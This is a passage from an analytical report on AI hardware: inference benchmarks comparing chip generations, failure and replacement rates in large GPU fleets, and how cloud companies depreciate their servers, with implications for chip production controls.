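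Most of the gap comes from memory and the links between chips. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at 8-bit precision. The eight H100s in a server have only 640 gigabytes in total, so the model has to be split across servers, which exchange data at 50 to 100 gigabytes a second. In a GB200 or GB300 rack, 72 chips exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second. Patel and colleagues could isolate the effect because Nvidia also sells the same Blackwell silicon in servers of eight chips, as the B200. At 60 tokens a second per user, a chip in the 72-chip rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200. At 130 tokens a second per user, when each chip handled only a few requests, the rack had almost no advantage and cost more per token.

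Software also accounts for some of the difference. Nvidia, which has an interest in making Blackwell look good, lent the hardware, and its engineers helped tune both the Hopper and the Blackwell configurations. Even so, poor tuning probably did not lower the older Hopper chips' results much. The H200's single-server results had not changed in four months, and SemiAnalysis judged them already close to the theoretical limit. Over about the same time, the B200's output doubled at some speeds.

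AMD's chips show more clearly that measured gaps between generations partly reflect which chips programmers spent their time on. The MI355X has a third more memory bandwidth than its predecessor, the MI325X, and slightly more memory, yet it produced almost four times as much text per chip on DeepSeek R1. AMD had not submitted results for the MI325X with the model spread over several servers, possibly because the software for this didn't work on that chip yet.

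Better software can also raise a chip's output by more than a new generation does. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training*, reported that software updates had raised the GB200's performance per watt fourfold. In another technique, the model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them together. At 150 tokens a second per user, this cut the GB300's cost from $2.35 per million tokens to $0.11. It improved results on every chip SemiAnalysis tried it on, including Hopper, so an unchanged stock of H100s can serve more users than it could a year ago.

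InferenceX fed models random text and didn't let them reuse work from earlier in a conversation, which its makers acknowledged as weaknesses. Real users, and especially agents, resend the same long history with every new step, and the chip can skip most of the processing if it has kept its intermediate results in memory. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replaces the random text with recordings of 393 coding sessions between SemiAnalysis staff and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The benchmark replays the requests in their original order and timing, for different numbers of simultaneous users.

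On this test a B300 was 12 times as cost-effective as an H100 when both ran Qwen3.5, a Chinese model with 397 billion parameters. On the much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro, with about 1.6 trillion parameters, the H200 was surprisingly competitive per dollar with the newer B200 when there were few users. As the number of users rose, the H200 ran out of memory for their histories and had to fetch them from the server's slower main memory, which made the waits unreasonably long. The B200 had the same problem at higher loads. Its own memory held 73% of the stored results it needed, while the B300, with 50% more memory, held 91% at twice the load.

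Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many to fit on a server of eight B200s. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights alone would fill 18 H100s. Quilici and colleagues found that Hopper chips performed poorly on it, and noted that nobody had put much effort into tuning the software for such old chips. The size of the model strongly affects the comparison between old and new chips. In NVIDIA's own summary of the AgentX results, a GB300 system produced up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as an H200 server on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much on Kimi K3.

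A separate test supports figures of this size. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models and hardware, measures how many coding agents a system can run at once per megawatt, with each running at an acceptable speed. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA GB300 Shows 20x Agentic AI Performance Gain Over Hopper* reports that the GB300 supported up to 20 times as many as the H200. These are all "up to" figures, so the typical gain is smaller. But even a third of a 20-fold gain is several times the improvement in arithmetic per watt listed in the chips' specifications.

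Epoch AI has tried to turn such results into a single number per chip. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) estimates how much agentic work each chip can do from its raw speed, memory and communication with other chips. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index holds the workload fixed and rates every chip relative to a GB300. It puts the GB300 at about 25 times an H100 and 1.9 times a B300, which has the same silicon but connects in groups of eight. The index is a model, not a direct measurement, but its results look plausible next to the measured ones. A GB300 costs 1.6 times as much as an H100, so it would deliver about 15 times the output per dollar, not far from the 12 times that AgentX measured for the B300.

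Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* combines the index with sales data and finds that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The average unit of computing power therefore became nearly 1.8 times as useful for running agents, because much of the new hardware had more memory and faster links.

Old chips are much worse for this work than their specifications suggest. A stock of 10,000 H100s equals about 4,000 GB300s by 8-bit speed, but only about 400 by the index. A government worried about a rival running huge numbers of agents on old chips therefore has less reason to worry than a count in H100-equivalents would imply.

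The same discount doesn't apply to other uses. None of these benchmarks measures training, in which a chip processes large batches of text at once and does much more arithmetic for each byte it reads. Raw computing speed is a better guide to training performance, and an H100 still has two-fifths the raw speed of a GB300. The discount is also much smaller for small models, because they fit on one old server. Someone with a secret stock of H100s could choose a model that suits those chips, whereas a cloud company has to run whatever its customers ask for.

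Owners can also partly work around a shortage of memory. WEKA and Nebius connected a shared store of fast drives to a server of eight B300s and, according to Nexithon Technologies, got 3.7 times as many tokens per hour over an eight-hour test. Without the extra storage, 60% of the server's work on incoming text had repeated earlier work. The H200's trouble with main memory suggests that older chips would gain less from this once they are busy, since they still have to load the stored results before using them.

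### Whether progress is slowing

Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose 37-fold from the P100 in 2016 to the GB300 in 2025, or 49% a year. The rate for 2023 to 2025 was also 49%, but a comparison of individual chips shows faster improvement before the H100 than after it. At the H100's 2025 price, performance per dollar rose about sixteenfold in the six years from the P100 to the H100, or 59% a year. Three years later, the GB300 offered 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar at that price, or 2.9 times at the H100's higher 2023 price, which is an improvement of 33% to 42% a year.

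Part of the early gain also came from adding circuits dedicated to the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use, a step designers can take only once. The V100 introduced these circuits in 2017, and the P100 had lacked them. No later change to the basic design of Nvidia's chips has raised their peak speed as much.

When each chip uses its shortest number format, the GB300 does 7.6 times as many operations per second as the H100. A factor of 2 comes from halving the length of the numbers from 8 bits to 4, and another 1.5 comes from extra 4-bit circuits, which don't speed up 8-bit work. The remaining 2.5 is the gain in 8-bit speed. Blackwell, the GB300's generation, joins two large pieces of silicon in one package where the H100 has one, which accounts for a factor of 2 within that gain. That leaves only about 1.25 for better circuits, higher clock speeds and smaller transistors combined.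 TSMC makes the two generations on close variants of the same process, so the transistors hardly shrank.

Precision can't keep falling for long. Nvidia's chips have gone from 16 bits to 8 to 4, and the next halving would leave 2 bits, enough for only four values. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly worse at 4 bits than at 8 on an easy test. Epoch AI's measure removes the gain from shorter numbers, but it still counts the GB300's extra 4-bit circuits. At its 8-bit speed, the GB300 offers about 1.5 times the H100's performance per dollar, less than the cheaper GB200 offers. Using that figure cuts the series' growth between its first and last quarters from about 40% a year to 30%.

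Packages can keep getting bigger for longer, but this saves less money. Two pieces of silicon cost about twice as much to make as one, so joining them improves speed per chip much more than speed per dollar. Smaller transistors used to reduce the cost of each operation, but now they reduce it only slightly, and CSET estimated in 2020 that the saving was already almost nothing.

Memory may be the tightest limit. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that a chip running agents can leave both its arithmetic circuits and its memory bandwidth partly idle because its memory has no room for more users. Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Inference* reports a related hypothesis that advanced packaging and taller stacks of memory alone won't sustain the current pace, because arithmetic performance grows much faster than memory and links. The researchers propose separating memory from computing and connecting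 the two with light, which would require a new kind of hardware.

More memory per chip also makes chip prices more sensitive to the price of memory. A GB300 has 278 gigabytes of memory, three and a half times as much as an H100. If memory prices rose by $10 a gigabyte, the chip would cost about $2,800 more to make. If Nvidia passed on only that amount, the chip's price would rise by 7%. But if it kept its usual markup of about four times cost, the price would rise by about $11,000, or 26%, canceling seven months of progress at 49% a year.

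Rubin is the first piece of evidence against a slowdown. NVIDIA specifies it at 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, 3.3 times as many as the GB300. If Rubin reaches buyers in volume a year and a half after the GB300 did, they could pay up to about $77,000 for it, 1.8 times the GB300's price, and it would still keep up with the price-performance trend of 49% a year.

Measured results differ on how much faster Rubin is than the GB300. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a 72-chip Rubin system was 95% faster than the GB300 in the September round of MLPerf, the industry's main set of standard speed tests. If that figure is right, Rubin could cost at most about $45,000, barely more than a GB300, and still keep to the trend. Software alone had improved some of Nvidia's results by up to 1.6 times in the roughly six months before that round, so Rubin's lead may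 grow as programmers learn to use it.

*Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) presents Nvidia's far larger claim that Rubin produces up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on agentic work, with tokens that cost up to 35 times less. Nvidia obtained the 30-fold figure at 160 tokens a second per user, much faster than most providers serve large models. SemiAnalysis was sceptical of a similar promise in 2024, when Nvidia said Blackwell would be up to 30 times as fast as the H100, but it later measured up to 98 times for the GB200 and conceded that Nvidia had promised too little. That result also came from an extreme speed, 116 tokens a second. Rubin will most likely be about twice as good for ordinary use and many times better for customers who pay for very fast answers.

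One large source of the recent gains looks harder to repeat. The number of chips that share fast links went from 8 to 72 with Blackwell, and the Rubin systems in these tests also have 72. Rubin still seems to have improved a good deal without a larger group, since a 95% gain in a year and a half is about 56% a year, not counting any rise in price.

Competition could also lower prices without any technical progress. Patel and colleagues put Nvidia's gross margin at 75%, which would mean that a $42,000 GB300 costs about $10,500 to make. If rivals forced the margin down to 50%, the price would halve and performance per dollar would double, which normally takes 1.7 years. In a sign of such pressure, EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Amazon's latest chip delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300 on one large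 model, though users waited longer for the first word of an answer. Such a price cut could happen only once, but it would affect the owner of an H100 as much as the arrival of a better chip would.

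## Data-centre records of failure, reuse and retirement

A fall in the price of compute can lead owners to retire a chip only if it still works. If AI chips wore out within three years, as press reports often claim, stocks outside a government's control would shrink quickly even if hardware improved slowly. Records from large data centres and supercomputers suggest that chips last much longer, although most cover chips that were young or lightly used.

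### Why a stoppage is not a dead chip

The best-known failure figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. Meta was counting stoppages of the whole job, which a fault in one chip can cause because the chips in a training run work in step. Software bugs caused 54 of the interruptions, and network switches and cables caused 35. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and automation handled the rest.

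Meta attributed 268 of the stoppages to the GPUs. (The paper gives their share as 58.7%, but the counts in its table come to 64%.) If each of these stoppages had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 11% of its H100s a year. The paper doesn't say how many chips Meta replaced, but the true rate is probably much lower, because many GPU faults go away after a restart.

*Leto* (2026), which describes a system for resuming interrupted training, calls a failure "hardware-operable" if the job can resume immediately on the same chips. It calls a failure "fatal" if someone must first reset, repair or replace the hardware, so a fatal failure may need only a reset. Restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, but 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Because these shares differ so much, no standard ratio can convert the number of stoppages into the number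 of dead chips.

Operators can also reduce stoppages without making the chips more durable. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 rate was 3.8, at eight chips per server. Faulty GPU processors were once the main cause of stoppages on the 32,000-GPU job, but their share fell to 7.4% after engineers fixed particular faults and isolated malfunctioning chips. Memory faults are now the main cause, at 22.9%. Together, these two causes account for about 3 stoppages a year per 100 chips, compared with 9 for the closest categories in Meta's table. The count may miss some failed chips, since a chip that engineers have already isolated can't stop the job.

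IBM's failure rates look worse. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If that rate is per eight-chip server, and every failure was in a GPU, then 3% to 7.5% of chips failed each year. Repaired servers return to service, so IBM would have lost fewer chips than that. An owner who can't send hardware back to the vendor, because the chips are smuggled or undeclared, would lose more than IBM.

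### How many chips operators replace

The clearest count of replacements comes from Delta, a computing system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that Delta's 448 A100s had 14,821 critical errors over 895 days, and that the operators replaced four of the chips. Delta's 608 H100s had 1,821 errors in 146 days, and the operators replaced two chips.

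Dividing replacements by total years of service gives an annual replacement rate of about 0.4% for the A100s and 0.8% for the H100s. With so few replacements, the 95% confidence intervals are wide: 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s, and 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. The difference between the two rates could easily be chance. Conditions at Delta were also fairly favourable to the chips. Its operators had stress-tested the system before the count began, which weeds out defective chips, and average utilisation was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s.

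*Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) covers a much larger fleet, the 27,756 V100s in the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, from January 2020 to May 2022. The researchers counted 295 double-bit errors, in which two bits flip in the same word of memory and the chip can detect the damage but not correct it. Only 112 chips had any. Of the 33 that had more than one, Oak Ridge decommissioned 11, or less than 0.02% of the fleet a year. This is a minimum replacement rate, because it excludes chips replaced for other reasons. The monthly number of double-bit errors did not rise as the chips aged.

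Summit's chips were lightly used, however. Their average power draw over the period clustered around 21, 49 and 76 watts, while an idle V100 draws about 50 watts and a working one more than 100, so most of them must have been idle most of the time. Oles and colleagues also found that heavier use over a chip's lifetime made later memory errors more likely, and compared that use to the mileage on a car.

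Titan, which Summit replaced, ran from 2012 to 2019 and had a much worse record. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of its failures, covers 19,319 GPUs. Of these, 3,093 first failed with a double-bit error and 1,127 by dropping off the bus, meaning the computer lost contact with the chip. Together, these failures affected 22% of the GPUs over at most about seven years, or at least 3% a year. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) notes that both were signs of failing resistors on the GPU boards and often led to replacement.

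| Fleet | Period | What the count covers | Yearly rate per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100s (Meta) | 54 days | 268 stoppages attributed to GPUs | about 11% if each killed a chip |
| 448 A100s (Delta) | 895 days | 4 replacements | 0.4% |
| 608 H100s (Delta) | 146 days | 2 replacements | 0.8% |
| 27,756 V100s (Summit) | 2.4 years | 11 chips decommissioned after repeated memory errors | at least 0.02% |
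| 19,319 older Nvidia GPUs (Titan) | up to 7 years | 4,220 first failures | at least 3% |

If 1% of chips were lost each year, an owner who started with 10,000 and never replaced any would have about 9,400 after six years. At 3% the owner would have 8,300, and at 11%, 5,000. Even an 11% loss rate would do little to limit a secret project. At the low end of the range Barnett cites, algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third of its previous level each year. That rate would make up for the loss of half the chips in about eight months.

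The failure rate may not stay steady, though. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* looks at Titan's bottom cages, which got the coldest air and where more than 95% of the GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival was still above 90% in the lowest positions, but just over 60% in the highest. If 95% of the chips in the highest positions also survived the first three years, they could then have failed at up to 14% a year. Goedecke is right that most of the chips outlived the three-year claim, but Titan also shows that chips with high survival over three years can fail much faster over the next three.

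### Where the three-year figure comes from

The claim that data-centre chips last one to three years goes back to a single remark by an unnamed Google architect. In October 2024, Tech Fund, an investor's account on X, posted part of an interview in which the architect said of chips in constant heavy use, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". Shilov reported the remark for Tom's Hardware, and TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) had repeated it by the end of the month. Nearly two years later, Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, presented it as the reason the industry is wasteful.

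Goedecke, who traced the remark, suspects that the interview came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer analysts' questions. Insiders paid this way have a reason to sound certain. The architect may still have known something about Google's chips, but gave only an estimate, without a count of failures.

Meta's figures are hard to reconcile with an average chip life of three years. At a steady failure rate, Meta would have lost about 800 H100s in those 54 days, three times the number of stoppages it attributed to GPUs. But a 54-day record can't rule out that chips wear out suddenly in their third year. Delta's A100s ran for almost two and a half years with four replacements, but at about half load.

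But Sayers' article also quotes Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, saying that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are at 100% utilisation. This probably means that every surviving chip is in use, and Vahdat doesn't say how many have failed. Still, a useful number of heavily used AI chips evidently last more than twice as long as the architect's maximum.

### Newer chips

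Nobody has a long record for Blackwell chips, which draw much more power than Hopper chips and so produce more heat. On Summit, Oles and colleagues found no significant link between high temperatures and double-bit errors, but they did find one between these errors and large swings in power over a few minutes. Training produces such swings. During the Llama 3 run, the data centre's power demand could change by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of chips paused or resumed together.

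Memory is the other reason for caution. On Delta, each H100 had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as each A100, mostly because it had 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 40. An H100 would have one such error about every ten years. A GB300, with 278 gigabytes, would have one every three and a half years if its memory is as reliable per gigabyte as the H100's.

Most of these errors don't permanently disable the chip. The A100 and H100 have spare rows of memory, and at the next reset they swap one in for the faulty row. Cui and colleagues found that this and other protections dealt with 92% of the H100's uncorrectable errors. But the spares are limited, so a chip with more memory may run out of them sooner, and operators replace chips that repeatedly fail to swap in a new row.

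### What takes a working chip out of service

Oak Ridge retired its Titan and Summit supercomputers for reasons other than chip failure. Goedecke writes that Titan could have kept running, but that the money and maintenance effort were better spent on newer hardware. Oak Ridge retired Summit in November 2024, after six years. 3DTested's *Summit supercomputer set to be retired in November* reports that the laboratory's newer Frontier machine had more than eight times Summit's performance and drew a little over twice the power, which gave it nearly four times the performance per watt.

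Cloud companies have kept old chips for even longer. In September 2023, Microsoft's Azure withdrew the P100 and the K80, which Nvidia released in 2014. It withdrew its main line of V100 machines in September 2025. These withdrawals came seven to nine years after each chip's release, although Azure bought some of its chips later and so used them for less time. Withdrawal dates vary between companies. WhiteFiber's *Understanding GPU Lifecycle*, a cloud provider's guide updated in May 2026, lists IBM and Google as still offering the P100.

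Software support ends at about the same age. In August 2025, eight years after the V100 came out, Nvidia dropped support for it and other Volta chips from version 13 of CUDA, the software that lets programs use its GPUs. Programs built with earlier versions still run on these chips. But developers of AI software gradually move to newer versions, so new models become harder to run on a V100, and the old drivers eventually stop getting security fixes.

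The end of software support is a good reason for a cloud company to retire a chip, because its customers expect current software and a secure machine. It matters much less to a government running a closed cluster for one purpose. The government can keep using the last version that works and pay programmers to adapt new models to it.

A lack of spare parts can be a harder limit. A failed power supply or circuit board can idle all eight chips in a server, and the owner may be unable to get a replacement once the manufacturer stops making the part. The owner of a single server has no other machine to take parts from, but someone with thousands of identical servers can dismantle a few to repair the rest. Summit's operators already moved GPUs between servers to keep the supercomputer reliable.

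A working chip also needs a suitable building. If a lease ends, or the owner wants the space for newer racks, the old servers need another site with enough power and the right cooling. A hall designed for liquid-cooled racks may not move enough air for older servers. A poorly cooled site could also shorten the chips' physical lives. Titan's GPUs failed sooner in the upper cages, where the air was warmer.

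### From training to lighter work

Before retirement, a chip usually moves to less demanding jobs. *Resetting GPU Depreciation*, from the technology analysis firm theCUBE Research, calls this the "value cascade". A chip trains large models in its first two years, then answers users' requests in real time in years three and four. In years five and six it does batch work that nobody is waiting for, such as processing documents overnight.

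The order makes sense, since lighter work depends less on fast links between chips. But the ages come from an analyst's model. Two years of training also looks short next to Epoch AI's median frontier life of 3.9 years, although Epoch AI counts from a design's release rather than from the day a particular chip starts work.

The evidence that operators keep old chips is better than the evidence that they move them through these stages. Goedecke reports that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, though some could be in reserve. CoreWeave's A100 contracts run into 2029. NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network* still lists 440 A100s, eight fewer than in the study, alongside newer H200s.

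None of these sources tracks the same chips from one use to the next, but Delta's job records show how much work suits older hardware. About 74% of its users' jobs ran on a single GPU, and only 2% used five or more. Delta serves university researchers, so the mix of jobs on a commercial cloud may be different.

Moving a chip to lighter work doesn't make it unfit for training. If the owner keeps the servers connected by their original fast network, they can be used for training again when a run is important enough. An inspector who found a large cluster of old chips processing documents would therefore have to count it as training capacity.

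## Depreciation schedules in company accounts

The companies that own most of the world's AI chips have to tell investors how long they expect to use their servers, because the estimate affects reported profit. Large cloud companies now mostly assume five or six years. Some investors think this is far too long. Even if they are right that the chips lose value faster than companies assume, the chips may still exist, so their argument does not establish the similar claim that old chips soon stop mattering.

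### Spreading the cost

When a company buys $100 billion of chips, it pays at once but spreads the expense over the chips' accounting life. The yearly share, called depreciation, is $33.3 billion if that life is three years and $16.7 billion if it is six. The six-year schedule therefore raises pre-tax profit by $16.7 billion in each of the first three years and lowers it by the same amount in each of the next three.

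The choice between a three-year and a six-year schedule matters now because spending on chips is growing so fast. Suppose the company has raised its purchases by half every year and buys $100 billion of chips this year. It reports $70 billion of depreciation on a three-year schedule, but only $46 billion on a six-year one. If it spent the same amount every year, the choice would eventually stop affecting its profit. After six years on the six-year schedule, it would be charging a sixth of each of six purchases, which adds up to one year's spending, and a three-year schedule gives the same total.

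Under American accounting rules, each company estimates how long it will use its equipment, so two companies can choose different periods for the same chip. According to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), a company may change its estimate when it has new information, and the new assumptions must be "supportable and auditable". An auditor can compare these assumptions with the company's past equipment retirements and its replacement plans, but can't yet verify a forecast for 2031. When the estimate changes, the company leaves past profits as reported and spreads the equipment's remaining cost over its new remaining life.

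The published depreciation periods cover more than AI chips, because the filings don't list GPUs separately but include them under servers and network equipment (Sean, 2026, *GPU Depreciation Explained*). International rules require companies to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life. According to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026), American rules don't require this, so an AI server's chips can share a schedule with its power supplies and with an ordinary web server.

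Spending figures have the same problem. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported $41 billion in capital spending for the quarter, about two-thirds of it on short-lived assets. These were mainly GPUs and CPUs (the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers), which the company didn't report separately.

### Longer lives, then a split

| Company | Server life in latest accounts | Changes since 2020, with effect on first-year expense |
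|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five to six years | 2022: four to five years (−$3.6 billion, including a change for networking equipment); 2024: five to six (−$3.2 billion); 2025: six to five for some equipment (+$1.4 billion) |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | July 2022: four to six years |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | Longer lives adopted between 2022 and 2024 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Up from four years; 2025: most equipment to 5.5 (−$2.9 billion) |
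| Oracle | Five or six years | Longer lives adopted between 2022 and 2024 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | 2023: five to six years (−$20 million) |

Most of the current depreciation periods come from Sean's summary of annual reports. For Oracle, the period is the range Cooper gives for the big companies as a group. The dates for Alphabet and Oracle come from Shaping Tomorrow's *AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess*.

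The early extensions provide little evidence about the useful life of AI chips. Amazon attributed its 2022 change to continuous improvement in its hardware, software and data-centre designs, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* reports that Microsoft gave a similar reason that July, crediting software that let it run its equipment more efficiently. Both companies made these changes before they had H100s in any quantity, so their evidence must have come mostly from ordinary servers.

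Amazon's 2025 cut in useful life is more informative. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the cut to the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI and machine learning. The change reduced that year's net income by $1.0 billion. Only a year earlier, the company had extended the useful life of its servers from five years to six.

Amazon doesn't say which equipment it moved back to a five-year schedule, but it was probably mostly AI servers, because the equipment's total value more than doubled within a year. The extra expense from the change rose from $217 million in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly $500 million in the fourth. Moving a new server from six years to five adds a thirtieth of its price to the yearly expense, so $500 million a quarter corresponds to about $60 billion of new equipment, or less if some of it was older. The same calculation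 for the first quarter gives about $26 billion.

Meta lengthened its depreciation schedule on 1 January 2025, the same day Amazon shortened its own. The companies' different uses for their servers could explain this, although critics have taken it as proof that the numbers are arbitrary. Amazon rents its servers to customers who can switch to a rival with newer ones, whereas Meta mostly uses its servers to run its own products. A chip that customers no longer want to rent could still be good enough for selecting advertisements on Instagram.

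Even Amazon's shorter depreciation schedule is five years. The companies have a motive to choose long schedules, but they also know more about their own hardware than outsiders do.

### The argument over $176 billion

Depreciation is becoming one of these companies' largest expenses. At Amazon's cloud business, it rose from $2.8 billion (11% of sales) in the first quarter of 2024 to $7.3 billion (19% of sales) in the first quarter of 2026.

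In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, accused the big cloud companies of overstating their profits by assuming that their chips last longer than they do. Burry called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that it would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to National Law Review, Burry based the estimate on what he believes is the real replacement cycle, closer to two or three years than the four to six over which the companies depreciate their chips.

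But Nvidia now releases a new design every year, and a company may well buy new chips every two or three years while keeping the old ones running. Burry's figure is right only if the old chips have lost nearly all their value by then, and proponents of production controls jump to much the same conclusion.

Resale value also narrows the gap. Cooper notes that a company planning to sell its chips after three years should subtract the expected sale price before it spreads the cost. If a $30,000 H100 can be sold for 45% of its price after three years, the owner records an expense of $5,500 a year. If the owner keeps the chip for six years, until it is worthless, the expense is $5,000 a year. Halving the life raises the yearly expense by only a tenth, so any estimate that shortens the life but leaves out the sale price will be much too high.

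The total depends on spending as well as chip life. Shaping Tomorrow cites a later estimate of roughly $200 billion over three years, which assumes that chips last four years. This estimate is larger than Burry's even though it assumes a longer chip life, presumably because the companies have been buying much more equipment than expected in 2025.

Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because that is how long they have seen them last and stay in use. This evidence is relevant, but Nvidia has an interest in the answer, since a chip that lasts longer is easier to justify buying. The evidence also mostly concerns chips from before 2023, when new generations came more slowly.

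Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave a different answer in November 2026, arguing that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. There is some support for this. Microsoft reported in July that improvements to chips, systems and software had together quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot AI assistants since the start of the year. But as with the software updates discussed earlier, such improvements make old chips more competitive only if old chips gain more than new ones. Nadella's argument is strongest for Microsoft's own work, where the company needs a certain amount of output and has no reason to pay for a faster chip.

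Cooper and National Law Review both reject the charge of fraud, and the public record supports them. The companies disclosed the changes, and several published the effect on their profits. Cooper adds that a company that assumes too long a useful life will later record higher depreciation, or a loss when it retires equipment early. That prospect discourages overly long estimates, but only weakly if the manager choosing them expects to leave within five years.

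A better criticism is that the companies charge the same depreciation every year. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) argues that their profits look too high at the moment for this reason, not because six years is too long. A chip earns most of its money early. In the competitive market described earlier, with compute per dollar growing 49% a year, a new H100 that just repays its price earns 52% of that price in its first year and 29% in its second. A six-year schedule charges only 17% in each. Because so many of the companies' chips are new, this overstates their profits even if every chip runs for the full six years.

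### How chip life changes the demand for new chips

In May 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs published *Tracking Trillions*, a model of what the AI build-out will cost. Lee and Greenbaum (2026) use forecasts of Nvidia's sales to estimate about $7.6 trillion of spending on chips, data centres and power between 2026 and 2031. They then vary the supply-side assumptions, leaving aside whether customers will want all that computing. They call the useful life of chips the "single most influential variable" in the total.

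The reason is that a company that wants to keep its capacity has to replace its chips when they reach the end of their lives. If chips last four years, it has to replace its 2026 purchases in 2030 and its 2027 purchases in 2031. If they last six years, the first replacements aren't due until 2032, after the model ends. Data-centre buildings last about 20 years and power equipment 25 or more, so nothing else in the model needs replacing so soon.

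Lee and Greenbaum put the usual estimate at four to six years. They think rents for A100s and H100s are high enough to suggest five to six years or more, but say the current shortage could be why rents are high.

This result matters for production controls because it concerns how long owners actually keep chips, rather than the lifetimes assumed in their accounts. Owners who maintain a fixed amount of computing replace a quarter of it each year if chips last four years, and a sixth if they last six. Longer lives therefore give a government fewer new sales to attach conditions to. This matters less at present because companies are buying most of their chips to expand, rather than to replace old ones.

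### What an old chip is worth

To test how much an outsider can learn about one company's chips, Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, reconstructed Meta's chip fleet from public data and listed every assumption in a public spreadsheet. Meta suits the exercise because it doesn't rent computing power to outsiders, which makes its figures easier to interpret, and because it has disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals.

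Rajgopal's main argument is that a company's accounts aren't necessarily right just because its old chips still work. Whether a company spreads the cost of its chips over too many years is a separate question from whether it spends enough to keep up with its rivals, and from whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. A chip could run for ten years and still have been a bad purchase, and a company could replace its chips quickly even though the old ones had plenty of value left.

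People in the dispute also mean different things by a chip's value. Rajgopal distinguishes four meanings, which can give very different values for the same chip. The table applies them to an H100 that cost $30,000 three years ago, using the earlier figures of $2.10 an hour for rent and $0.58 an hour for running costs, with compute per dollar improving by 49% a year.

| Kind of value | Amount | Basis |
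|---|---|---|
| Book value | $15,000 | Purchase price less three years of a six-year schedule |
| Value in use | $16,900 | Rent for three more years, less running costs, if the chip is never idle |
| Exit value | Under $15,000 | Used H100s sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year, according to National Law Review |
| Replacement value | $9,100 | Price of the same computing power in new chips |

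Burry's argument sounds most convincing when applied to replacement value, since new chips can supply the same computing for less than a third of the original price. But the owner decides whether to keep the H100 running based on its value in use.

US accounting rules require a company to write down an asset only if the undiscounted cash it expects from the asset is less than the asset's book value. This H100 would narrowly pass that test. If customers rented it for only 90% of its hours, it would bring in about $13,700 and fail. But companies usually test whole groups of assets together, so profitable equipment can offset the shortfall on a chip like this one. The absence of write-downs is therefore weak evidence that old chips are still worth what the accounts show.

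Rajgopal also borrows Warren Buffett's distinction between depreciation and the amount a business must spend to keep its competitive position, which can be larger. That amount is more relevant to the case for production controls because it reflects how much new hardware a company must buy to stay at the frontier. A company with thousands of working H100s and an accurate depreciation schedule may still need a huge number of new chips to keep up with its rivals.

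### Whether schedules affect what owners do

A depreciation schedule is a forecast for investors, and chips often stay in use longer than it predicts. No company in the table has a schedule longer than six years. Microsoft used a four-year schedule until mid-2022, but Azure kept its main line of V100s until September 2025, eight years after the chip's release. Zeoli reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, which Zeoli counts as nine years after launch, although Google may have bought some of them after launch.

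Accounts are also a poor way to count chips. A fully depreciated chip has a book value of zero, even if it is still in constant use. Depreciation doesn't begin until equipment enters service, so depreciation figures leave out unfinished projects, which National Law Review put at more than $100 billion for the large cloud companies in late 2025. A government that wanted to know how much computing power a company had would learn much more from a list of its chips by model and age.

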